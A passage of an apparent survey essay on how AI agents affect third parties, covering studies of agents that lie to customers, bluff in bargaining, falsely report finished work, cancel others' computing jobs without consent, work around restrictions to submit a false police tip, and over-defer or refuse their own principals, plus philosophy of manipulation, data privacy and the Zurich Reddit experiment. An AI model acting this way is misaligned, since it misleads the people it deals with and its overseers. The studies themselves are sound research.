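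Empowerment is closer to Berlin's view, since it counts every distinguishable result regardless of what the person prefers. Pettit thinks Berlin's argument supports the stronger view that a person is unfree if someone else has the power to close their options, even if they never use it. On that view, a bystander is less free simply because a nearby assistant can freeze them. Yang and colleagues' measure wouldn't reflect this loss, because it falls only when something actually reduces the bystander's influence.

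Counting every result can also favor useless options over useful ones. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person has three steps and might hold any one of four goals. A robot can either give them a board of seven switches that do nothing useful, or let them reach whichever goal they hold. With the switches, they can flip one of seven or none at each step, which makes 8³ possible histories and 9 bits of empowerment. With the goals, there are only 13 possible histories, or about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximized empowerment would choose the switches, leaving every goal out of reach. If the robot later replaced the switches with access to the goals, the person's empowerment would fall by 5.3 bits, even though they could now reach any of the four goals.

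Heitzig and Potham therefore measure power by what a person could achieve:

power = log₂ Σ C_g^ζ

C_g is the probability that the person would reach goal g if they tried, discounted for delay. The sum runs over a wide range of possible goals, and ζ is a number above 1 that gives more weight to goals the person can reach reliably. Someone who can reach any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power. The measure can fall when a person has too many options to choose well among them, whereas maximizing empowerment would mean offering as many options as possible.

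The difference also matters in less contrived cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues ranked states in randomly generated environments where every outcome was a possible goal, which excludes useless switches. Even so, the rankings by empowerment and by goal attainment had an average correlation of only 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The goal-based measure comes closer to what people care about, but it needs a list of goals and a model of how people pursue them. Empowerment is easier to calculate when the assistant knows nothing about a passerby. A fall in empowerment is a reason to look for harm, but it doesn't prove there was any. The hallway still matters to a bystander who doesn't need it today, because they may need it tomorrow and the assistant can't tell.

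### An assistant for everyone

In the gridworlds, only the user has an assistant. Giving one to everyone affected might seem fairer. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this arrangement with language-model agents in 77 scenarios across four simulated settings. Researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs, developers shared a queue for merging code before a release, patients shared a clinic's calendar, and groups of friends or travelers shared an order or a booking.

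In each setting, they compared a coordinator, a single agent serving everyone, with a team in which each person had their own agent. They ran teams with and without messaging between agents, usually 20 times per scenario, and used up to five models. The table gives the results for two of Anthropic's models, with teams that could send messages. The computing and code figures are shares of the best achievable value. The clinic figures are the share of urgent patients who got an appointment by their deadline without leaving the patient they displaced without one.

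| Setting | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

Each scenario with a shared order or booking included one person's specific request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule, and coordinators honored it about twice as often as teams did. With the computing budget, teams that couldn't send messages did far worse still, at 7% for Opus 5 and 2% for Sonnet 5. But in the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5 did better without messages.

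Every person here is the principal of one agent and a third party to all the others, so the gap doesn't measure only how much agents hurt outsiders. Much of it came from agents doing too little. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever took an action fell from 66% to 10%. In the clinic, Opus 5's agents often hurt the urgent patients they were acting for by deferring too much to third parties. They booked the urgent patient for a later day because they wouldn't move someone else's routine appointment, even though they could have rebooked that person.

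OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen stopped or cut back other people's computing jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs with such interference usually had higher total scores than runs of the same scenario without it. A coordinator acting for the jobs' owners might have made the same cuts, but in the team someone else's agent made them without asking, and the total score doesn't reflect that difference.

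Agents also overrode people's requests in the shared orders and bookings, for instance by removing an item that someone had asked for. This happened at least once in 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model. One cause was that, although the agent that placed the final order had almost always been sent the request, the message had reached its working context in only 47% to 67% of runs.

Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a check that blocked the final order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honored the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% when they reran the cases unchanged. In the clinic, instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from other callers raised the Opus 5 team's success rate to 95%, higher than a coordinator achieved without those instructions. Fixes like these need someone who runs the ordering platform or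 can instruct every agent, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that agents working for different people may meet where nobody can do either.

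## How do language-model agents treat the people they deal with for someone else?

The agents that shared computing budgets and clinic calendars hurt people mostly by overriding their requests or doing too little for them. An agent that talks to people can also mislead them. The theory of steering learners leaves this out, because its learners respond only to what the steerer does. Since late 2025, several groups have tested whether agents that sell, bargain or handle complaints for a principal are honest with the people on the other side, though other language models play nearly all of those people.

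### Training to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories. They were told to stay truthful. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, each of whom chose between two messages. The simpler training method taught the models to imitate the messages that most of the audience preferred. The other method, called text feedback, also taught them to predict what the audience would think of each message.

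GPT-4o then compared about a thousand new messages per task with their source material. The table gives the results for text feedback. The win rate is how often the trained model beat its untrained version, so 50% means no gain.

| Task | Model | Win rate | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
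| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric, which El and Zou also count as a harm, rose from 26.7% to 29.9% of Qwen's campaign statements and from 23.0% to 25.0% of Llama's. Posts that encouraged unsafe behavior became slightly more common with both models.

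The effect is clearest in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled, from about 17 of 1,024 posts to 49. Some errors were small, such as a post that put the death toll of a bombing in Pakistan at 80 when the article said at least 78.

The evidence on sales is much weaker. The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% rise is for Llama and amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. GPT-4o graded each set of pitches three times, and two of the three passes found the same rate of misleading pitches, 2.54%, before and after training. The abstract's election figures also come from different models.

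It also isn't clear that deception won the audience over. With the simpler method, Qwen's pitches became 57% more likely to misrepresent the product, but their win rate was only 50.1%. Llama's social media posts won more often while containing less disinformation. When the researchers described the audience by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography, misrepresentation and populism still rose, but election disinformation didn't change on average.

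The gain in persuasiveness carried over to real people. They preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 pairs of product descriptions, or 56.2%. This test doesn't show whether the false claims attracted them. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabrications, which might discourage a model from making things up.

The comparison is also limited because its baseline is an untrained model. Training on messages picked at random might also have made a model less accurate, so some of the increase could come from the extra training itself and not from competing for an audience.

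### Bargaining for profit

In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), AI buyers and sellers bargained over cheap goods such as rice and soap. Each buyer had a maximum price and each seller had a minimum. In each of up to six rounds, both sides sent a message and an offer, and they traded at the midpoint of the two offers once the buyer's reached the seller's. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B, and each model bargained against copies of itself 80 times per condition.

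In two of the conditions, one side knew both limits and the other knew only the range containing its opponent's limit. GPT-5.2 graded the informed side's honesty about its own limit from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful even against its own interest), with 2 meaning that it withheld information without lying. All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, which mostly reflects misleading statements rather than outright lies. In one bargain, a seller that could have accepted $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price. The uninformed side was mildly credulous, averaging 2.3 to 2.7 on a similar scale.

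The bluffing didn't help here, though whether a negotiator may bluff about its limit is a separate question. The uninformed side took 58% to 70% of the available gains from trade, the opposite of what standard bargaining theory predicts. Not knowing the other side's limit worked somewhat like a commitment, because the uninformed side opened with an offer beyond that limit about two thirds of the time and the informed side gave ground.

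The researchers then trained another model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding it for its share of the gains but not for deception. When the seller would accept no less than $1 and the buyer would pay no more than $2, training the buyer lowered the average price by about 45 cents, and training the seller raised it by 35 or 47 cents, depending on the algorithm. The trained side also became less honest, by 0.35 points for buyers and up to 0.72 for sellers. With more expensive goods, prices moved in the same directions and honesty also fell.

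With one algorithm, the average price rose above the buyer's limit, so buyers paid more than the goods were worth to them. This directly harmed the buyers, although they had access to their own limits and could have refused. An untrained small model may accept a deal that most people would turn down.

Lying caused only part of the harm. When the researchers removed the messages and left only the offers, the trained buyer's price advantage almost disappeared in the condition they tested. The trained seller still got higher prices, but it closed 2.5% of deals instead of 63%. Its aggressive offers set the price, and the messages seem to have helped get them accepted.

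Training both sides for profit left them collectively worse off, much as selfish routing did with the self-driving cars. They reached fewer deals, and their combined gains fell by up to 14% of what was available.

GPT-5.2 was both one of the bargainers and the grader. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, regrade the transcripts. It ranked the experiments in almost the same order but gave different absolute scores. As a small human check, one of the researchers graded 20 bargains.

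### Denying customers what they are owed

A customer who believes a false statement about their rights may lose money that already belongs to them, whereas a buyer who hears a bluff can still walk away. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, which tests whether customer-service agents make false statements about customers' rights when the company deploying them would prefer not to pay.

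The benchmark has 112 cases in eight areas, including airline refunds, security deposits, health insurance and debt collection. In 64 of them, a real law or company policy entitles the customer to what they ask for, and in the other 48 the company is right to refuse. Before each conversation, the model answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed, and the researchers score deception only if it answers correctly. This helps separate lying from ignorance, which the audience experiments couldn't do.

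The agent then talks to a simulated customer under one of three sets of instructions. The honest version instructs the agent to follow policy. The incentive version gives it a business reason to avoid paying but doesn't mention lying. The instructed version instructs it to deny the entitlement and invent an explanation, and includes examples. The table shows the share of conversations in which selected models made a false claim, averaged over customers with high, medium and low initial trust.

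| Model | Incentive | Instructed to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 96% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 13% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 37% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| All 18 models | about 24% | about 69% |

With the honest instructions, the rate was at most 2.1% in the 16 models for which the researchers report it, so ordinary error explains little of the difference. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 show that a model can do this job and almost never lie, even when ordered to.

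The label "incentive" makes the lying in the middle column sound more spontaneous than it was. In the refund cases, the agent's instructions were to avoid a cash refund "by any means available to you in the conversation". The company had already asked for a wrongful outcome, and the agent chose to get it by lying. A company that merely rewarded its agents for results might see less lying.

Some of the false claims were also about side issues, such as an invented fee or deadline. Among 15 models with saved transcripts, the agent told the customer about the correct option at some point in a third of the conversations in which it lied under the incentive. The deception rate falls from 21.9% to 14.7% if those conversations are excluded from the count of deceptive ones.

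Customers' initial trust hardly affected how often agents lied, but lies worked more often on trusting customers. Among the 11 models that lied most, lies told under the incentive succeeded about 18% of the time with wary customers and 58% with trusting ones. The researchers had told the trusting customers to accept plausible explanations, so this result is weak evidence of how often real people would be fooled. The grading is more reliable, because GPT-5.1 had to quote a false statement by the agent before counting a lie, and its verdicts matched the human consensus in 93% of gradings on a sample of 60 conversations.

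The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B further to see whether they could change its honesty. Before this training, it lied in 51% of test conversations under the incentive. Training it on its own conversations in which the customer got what they were owed cut this to 40%, while training it on those that ended as the company preferred left the rate almost unchanged, at 52%. The second result is at most weak evidence against the idea that training for profit produces lying, because the model had fewer such conversations to learn from. Only 10% of its original conversations had ended the company's way, compared with 49% for the customer's.

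In another version, GPT-5.1 labeled each conversation as deceptive or honest, and the model learned from one kind or the other. How often the model lied when it had an incentive to didn't clearly change. But in conversations with no incentive to lie, the success rate of its occasional lies rose from 41% to 77% after training on deceptive conversations and to 76% after training on honest ones. Since both kinds of training had about the same effect, the extra training itself seems to be responsible. An audit that only counted lies would have missed this increase in their success rate.

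### Pressure, rewards and requests

If a prompt can turn an honest agent into a deceptive one, it helps to know which parts of the prompt matter. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DECEPEVAL*, wrote 1,532 pairs of tasks that differ in one respect. One version is routine, and the other adds one of four conditions:

- pressure, such as a warning that a missed deadline could get the agent replaced
- incentive, such as a reward for a high ranking
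- opportunity, such as a system that checks only whether the attachments are there
- conflict, such as a department that wants its original conclusion on a claim kept despite new evidence

Nine models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT 5.6-Sol and Grok 4.5, did the tasks. On average, adding a condition such as an incentive or pressure raised the deception rate from 10% to 51% in tasks that involved using tools and reporting the results, from 10% to 37% in coding, and from 31% to 87% in long tasks with changing information. Grok 4.5's rate in the long tasks rose from 3% to nearly 100%. In the tool-use tasks, incentives produced the most deception in eight of the nine models, and pressure produced the least in seven.

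Claude Opus 5, the only model tested with all four conditions combined, deceived less often than it did with an incentive alone. Its deception rate in tool-use tasks fell from 58.7% to 19.3%, and it refused outright much more often. A prompt with so many reasons to cheat may have looked more suspicious than a single reward, which could pass for ordinary business.

Most of this deception concerned the agent's own work, such as claiming to have downloaded a file that didn't exist. The person misled was often the principal. Third parties are affected indirectly, for instance when a claims department relies on a report that hides evidence in the claimant's favor. The results are better evidence about when agents deceive than about how they treat outsiders. Another model, Claude Fable 5, did the grading and agreed with a panel of volunteers on 97 of 100 cases.

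*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) looks more directly at where the pressure on an agent comes from. Its 828 cases cover tasks such as setting wages, giving financial advice and advertising on a platform. The agent can harm outsiders in ways such as paying less than the minimum wage, hiding a fee or offering a woman a lower salary than an equally qualified man. The researchers test each underlying decision under three kinds of pressure: the agent has only a performance goal, the user asks it to break the relevant rule, or someone else in the scenario, such as a manager or client, asks it to.

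The eight models broke the rules in 10% to 30% of their actions when they were given only a performance goal. An explicit request from the user raised the rate for six of them. But every model obeyed a limit on risky investments when the user asked it to exceed that limit, while two models exceeded the limit more than 90% of the time when given just a target for returns. An explicit request seems to make a violation easier to recognize. All eight models would therefore have passed a safety test of this rule that used only explicit requests to break it.

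A program reaches most of these verdicts by comparing the wage or trade the agent entered with a legal or regulatory threshold, without relying on another model's judgment. Ling and colleagues also ran agents for 30 rounds with rising targets, and some that had complied at first began to break rules.

### Loyalty to the principal

Other benchmarks address the opposite concern, that an agent will be too open with the people it meets. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* describes an agent selling a used car for $15,000, with instructions not to reveal that the owner would take $12,000. If a buyer asks for the lowest acceptable price, an agent used to helping whoever it talks to may reveal it.

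Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 models on conversations in which an agent deals with someone on behalf of its principal. The scoring penalizes leaking the principal's secrets, giving in to pressure and refusing legitimate requests. Nine models failed in at most about 20% of cases. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-27B failed in 54% to 75%, mostly because they refused their own principal's requests.

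In the benchmark, the counterparty appears mainly as a threat. In their prompt for improving loyalty, the researchers call the counterparty an "adversarial stranger" and tell the agent to treat the stranger's credentials and claims of urgency as negotiating tactics. A request from the counterparty counts as legitimate only if the principal has authorized the topic. Some cases require the agent to protect other people, for example by keeping witnesses' names private. The prompt also includes a rule to signal firmness without fabricating anything, but the benchmark does not score honesty toward the counterparty. An agent could leak nothing and still falsely tell the buyer that the owner would never go below $14,000.

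Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, built a larger benchmark of 10,298 samples and trained models on it. In the part about keeping secrets, another model plays an opponent who reads the agent's reply and tries to work out the principal's private facts. The reward is

R = U − 0.5L

where U measures progress on the principal's task and L measures how much the opponent could recover. Training cut Llama-3.1-8B's leakage from 37.0% to 5.6% and slightly improved its performance on the tasks. In the other part, the agent learns to ignore manipulative claims and base its decisions on evidence the principal has authorized.

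The reward has no term for truth, so a false answer that misled the opponent would reduce L just as well as a polite refusal. A model trained this way learns to treat questions from the other side as attempts to extract something, but it gets no practice in recognizing when it owes the other side an answer. The researchers treat truthfulness as a limit on loyalty, but they leave out cases where the law requires disclosure, such as earlier visa refusals on an immigration application, even though loyalty and honesty would conflict most sharply there.

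They did check whether the models had learned to lie instead of keeping quiet. A model looked for false or misleading statements in 500 replies from each model, before and after training, and people reviewed the ones it flagged. At most 3.1% of replies contained such statements, and the rates were similar before and after training. This was the only test in either project that measured honesty to outsiders alongside loyalty, and it offers encouraging evidence that an agent can learn to keep a secret without learning to lie. But people reviewed only the flagged statements, so they would not have caught lies that the model missed.

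Anthropic's experience was less encouraging. Li and Shi cite the company's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, according to which training the previous version, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Anthropic removed that training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating. The other experiments fit this account, since Opus 4.7 was the least honest of the five bargainers and Opus 4.8 almost never lied to customers on KnownLieBench. But those results come from different tests, and the two versions may differ in many other ways.

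### Optimization, instructions or error

The bargaining experiments are the best evidence that optimizing for a principal can itself make an agent less honest, because the prompts were the same before and after training and the reward was profit alone. But they tested only one small model, which couldn't reason at length before answering. Instructions had a larger effect in the customer-service tests, where they nearly tripled the average rate of false claims. That is partly good news for outsiders, because a company can change its instructions much more easily than a model's training, and someone can be held responsible for writing them.

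Agents can also harm outsiders when nobody intends it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including US government sites. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

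No principal obviously stood to gain from misleading the police. The police had no part in the model's task, so they were closer to bystanders than to counterparties, and benchmarks that score only an agent's dealings with its assigned counterparty would miss a case like this. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact of the incidents minimal. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

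## Which kinds of influence require consent?

Lying to a customer about a refund is wrong on almost any view, whether or not the customer agreed to talk to the agent. But much of the influence described so far involved no lie. A self-driving car edges over until another driver brakes, a lender's cutoff leads applicants to pay down debts, and a purchasing agent mixes haggling with fair offers to get better goods. None of the people influenced gave permission, and it isn't obvious that anyone should have asked them.

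Consent waives a claim, a right that one person holds against another. A patient has a claim that a surgeon not cut them open, and by consenting they give it up for one operation. Consent isn't needed where there is no claim. Someone who guesses from a stranger's umbrella that the stranger expects rain doesn't need permission, and neither does a friend who argues openly for a different restaurant. So it makes sense to ask whether people had a claim against a system's influence before asking whether they consented to it.

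Only the person who holds a claim can waive it, so a user who accepts an assistant's terms of service can't consent on behalf of the people the assistant deals with. Most medical ethicists hold that manipulation invalidates consent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), so a system can't justify its influence by manipulating people into agreeing to it.

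### An argument against steering

The main argument that steering requires consent goes like this:

1. People have a claim that others not influence them by bypassing or exploiting their reasoning.
2. A system tuned to a person's predicted responses often influences them in that way.
3. Third parties usually haven't waived the claim.
4. So the system wrongs them, even if it costs them nothing.

Suppose a woman is selling her piano online. A buyer's AI agent predicts from her past messages that she accepts offers more readily late at night, when she is tired. It waits until 11 p.m. and offers a fair price of $400, and she accepts. If the argument is sound, the agent may have wronged her even though it told her nothing false and she lost no money.

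### Is there a claim to be reasoned with?

People often defend such a claim by citing Immanuel Kant, who held that we must never treat others merely as means. Someone who buys bread uses the baker as a means, but not merely as a means, because the baker agrees to the trade. In Kant's example of wrongful treatment, a borrower promises to repay a loan that he knows he can't repay. The lender can't agree to what the borrower is really doing, because the plan works only if the lender doesn't know about it.

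The piano seller is a harder case, since she thought about the offer and made up her own mind. The philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that manipulation usually works through people's reasoning instead of bypassing it. The manipulator gets someone to respond badly to their own reasons, and so uses that person's capacity to reason for the manipulator's ends. His account would cover an agent that waits until the seller is too tired to think carefully.

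P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment" suggests another basis for the claim. In ordinary relationships, people resent, thank and forgive each other, which only makes sense if they see each other as answerable for what they do. Strawson contrasts this with an "objective" attitude, in which one sees a person as something to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". A company that represents people as a set of predicted responses and picks whichever action produces the response it wants takes a very similar attitude toward them.

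Strawson's essay is about moral responsibility, and he doesn't say that the objective attitude is always wrong. He thinks people can temporarily take it even toward ordinary adults, for instance when making policy. A traffic engineer who times the lights to slow drivers down doesn't wrong them. Strawson helps to explain why people dislike being managed, but we need a further argument to show that they have a right not to be.

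Some philosophers deny that people have any general claim of this kind. Sarah Buss points out that people who are manipulated still make their own choices, and that manipulation is a pervasive and often valuable part of life, including romance. Shlomo Cohen counts soothing someone's insecurities to make a conversation go better as manipulation. A natural reply is that the claim is only a presumption, which holds unless something in the situation defeats it. Misdirection is fine in a football match because the game allows it, and an interrogator may trick a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is because lives are at stake. The argument above needs only a presumption of this kind.

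Sophie Gibert raises a more serious objection. She argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right, so people have no separate claim against manipulation itself. On her view, the piano seller would have a complaint if the agent had no right to read her old messages, but perhaps not otherwise. Critics usually reply with cases of harmless manipulation that still seems wrong. In one of the encyclopedia's cases, a man manipulates a friend into not going back to an abusive partner. He may have done the right thing overall, but an honest way would have been better, and it is hard to say which other right he infringed. Gibert could answer that he did nothing wrong. If she is right, many systems that exploit only people's timing or mood do not wrong them.

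### Three accounts of manipulation

People who agree that some influence requires consent disagree about which kinds do. Some theories define manipulation as influence that bypasses reasoning. Taken literally, this covers little besides hypnosis and subliminal advertising. A definition that included all non-rational influence would be far too broad, since it would cover dressing up for a job interview. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum instead define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of.

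The trickery account, which Robert Noggle proposed in 1996, says that manipulators try to give people faulty beliefs, desires or emotions, such as unwarranted guilt. A third account defines manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. An example is a doctor who makes clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The accounts give different verdicts on tactics that an AI agent might use:

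| Tactic | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling a customer that a valid refund has expired | Yes | Yes | No |
| Timing an offer for when a seller is tired | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Sending 30 reminders to accept an offer | No | No | Yes |
| Giving accurate reasons that the person can check | No | No | No |

All three accounts allow the open use of good reasons, but none covers every tactic that seems manipulative. Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition of manipulation, influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness, covers more of them. It includes the false refund claim and the late-night offer, and also the reminders if they are aimed at someone who can't resist nagging. But it doesn't explain what these tactics have in common, and some philosophers, including Cohen, think no strict definition is possible.

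Many definitions of manipulation are also hard to apply to software because they require an intention to lead someone astray. An algorithm that tests many versions of a message and keeps whichever gets the most sales may have no such intention. Michael Klenk, who argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that the trickery account fails, has proposed that manipulators are negligent because they try to influence someone without caring whether their method reveals any reasons to that person. This account fits optimized systems well and places responsibility on the people who chose the objective and didn't check what the system did to achieve it.

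### Do optimized systems bypass reasoning?

Some of the best evidence suggests that AI persuades people mainly by informing them. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters, professional canvassers and other people in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, apparently because they supplied more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed and length. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) defines persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and distinguishes it from manipulation, which deceives them. By that definition, an AI that persuades people with accurate facts isn't manipulating them.

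However, people can't check dozens of facts in the middle of a conversation, and *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that the same skill also works for falsehoods. If a system's reward depends only on how people respond, the reward doesn't favor a good argument over a bad one that works equally well. The experiments on winning over audiences suggest that this can make models less truthful, though the effects were mostly small and inconsistent. So "often" in the second premise is too strong. A safer claim is that such a reward doesn't determine whether a system informs people or exploits them, so someone has to check.

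Hidden influence can also be weak. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of an AI assistant. For eight weeks, one version covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

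The main obstacle to covert persuasion was a lack of opportunity. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the assistant, 40% of people in the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. This is reassuring about how much damage a covert persuader could do, but it doesn't show that covert persuasion is permissible, because the objection concerns how the influence works, not how much it changes people's views.

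### Has anyone agreed to this?

The best objection to the premise that third parties haven't waived their claim is that people sometimes waive claims without saying so. A boxer who steps into the ring can't complain about being punched, and someone who advertises a piano expects buyers to haggle. By the same reasoning, drivers accept that other drivers will try to influence them, and people who argue online accept that others will try to change their minds.

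People consent only to what they understand they are accepting. A boxer who agrees to a fight hasn't agreed to be hit with a weighted glove, and a seller who expects haggling has probably never imagined a buyer that predicts when she will be tired. People also need a reasonable way to refuse. David Hume compared citizens who supposedly consent to a government by staying in the country to a man carried onto a ship while asleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. Pedestrians can't avoid every street with self-driving cars, so walking outside isn't consent to whatever the cars do.

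So influence can wrong people even if they lose nothing, though such people may seem to have little to complain about. According to the encyclopedia, few people, if any, defend the view that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. The piano seller's complaint may be minor, and a loss would make it worse. The buyer is also badly placed to judge that the seller lost nothing, since she might have got $450 in the morning.

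### Prediction without influence

A system that only predicts doesn't need consent to influence people, because a forecast that nobody acts on doesn't influence anyone. Any complaint about it has to rest on something else, such as privacy. A car that predicts a pedestrian's next step uses what anyone on the street can see, and it discards the data a moment later. But when a company infers from a woman's shopping that she is pregnant, she may have wanted to decide who knows. The inference can be objectionable even if she made every purchase in public view.

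Asking each person's permission would be the obvious way to protect this kind of claim. It fails because data about one person also reveals things about others. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, measure this as leaked information, the amount by which shared data reduces a platform's error in estimating a person's trait:

I_i = σ_i² − min E[(X_i − x̂_i)²]

X_i is person i's trait, x̂_i is the platform's estimate of it from everyone's shared data, and σ_i² is the average squared error of an estimate made without any data.

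Suppose two sisters' traits each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Each sister's data measures her own trait with noise that also has a variance of 1. If only one sister sells her data, the platform gains 0.5 units of information about her. It also gains about 0.41 units (0.9²/2) of information about her sister, which is 81% of what it would have learned from her sister's data alone.

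This also changes the price at which she will sell. Suppose each sister values her privacy at 2 per unit, while the information is worth 1 per unit to the platform, so it would be best if neither sold. Each sister would want at least 1 for her data if the other kept hers private. But once the other has sold, selling reveals only another 0.22 units about her, so she will accept 0.44. The platform can therefore buy both sisters' data for 0.44 each and learn 0.63 units about each of them. Each sister loses privacy worth 1.25 and is paid 0.44, which leaves her worse off by 0.81, the value to her of what her sister's data revealed about her.

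Both sisters sell voluntarily and can fully understand the sales, but both end up worse off. The model assumes that people settle on the outcome the platform prefers. At a price of 0.44, neither sister would want to be the only one selling. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the market works efficiently if the people who value their privacy most have data unrelated to anyone else's. Otherwise, the market can be inefficient, and closing it would sometimes be an improvement. Competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse.

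People can also benefit from data that others share. *The Economics of Social Data* (2020) describes a market in which consumers may learn about their own preferences from other people's data. When only the seller learns from that data, sharing it clearly hurts those consumers.

Giving everyone a veto over data that reveals something about them wouldn't work either, since a man could then forbid his sister from taking a DNA test. Acemoglu and colleagues propose that an intermediary transform each person's data before the platform receives it, removing whatever is correlated with other people. Unlike anonymization, which hides the person who shares the data, this method hides everyone else. People would have to trust the intermediary, and the method would be of little use in medical research, where those correlations are often what researchers want to study. A society has to decide collectively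 how much anyone may infer about people who share nothing.

### The Zurich experiment

Researchers or companies may also not ask for consent because they believe asking would spoil what they want to do. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, although its rules banned AI-generated comments. Users of the forum post an opinion, others argue against it, and the original poster awards a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind.

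The team's summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes an experiment that randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of reply. A generic reply drew only on the post itself. For a personalized reply, a model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had previously earned deltas. Each time, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, another model chose which to use, and an account that appeared to belong to a person posted it after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

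| Reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Trained on past winners | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human comments | 3% | 2–3% |

The team replied to 1,061 posts, but these results cover only the 478 that weren't later deleted. If people who weren't persuaded were more likely to delete their posts, the rates are too high. A delta also doesn't show that someone's mind stayed changed. Still, the gap between the AI and human comments is large. Profiling the posters made almost no measurable difference to how persuasive the comments were, so if it wronged them, it did so by prying into their lives.

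In many of the comments, the accounts posed as invented people, including a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzed 1,532 of the comments and found that 42.9% claimed an identity or personal experience. The researchers who posted the comments had reviewed each one beforehand to make sure it wasn't harmful.

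The moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the researchers' defense that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rules and that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. The information scientist Casey Fiesler called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias also called it unethical. According to the moderators, the university issued the lead researcher a formal warning but declined to block publication, saying the study gave important insights and the risks were minimal.

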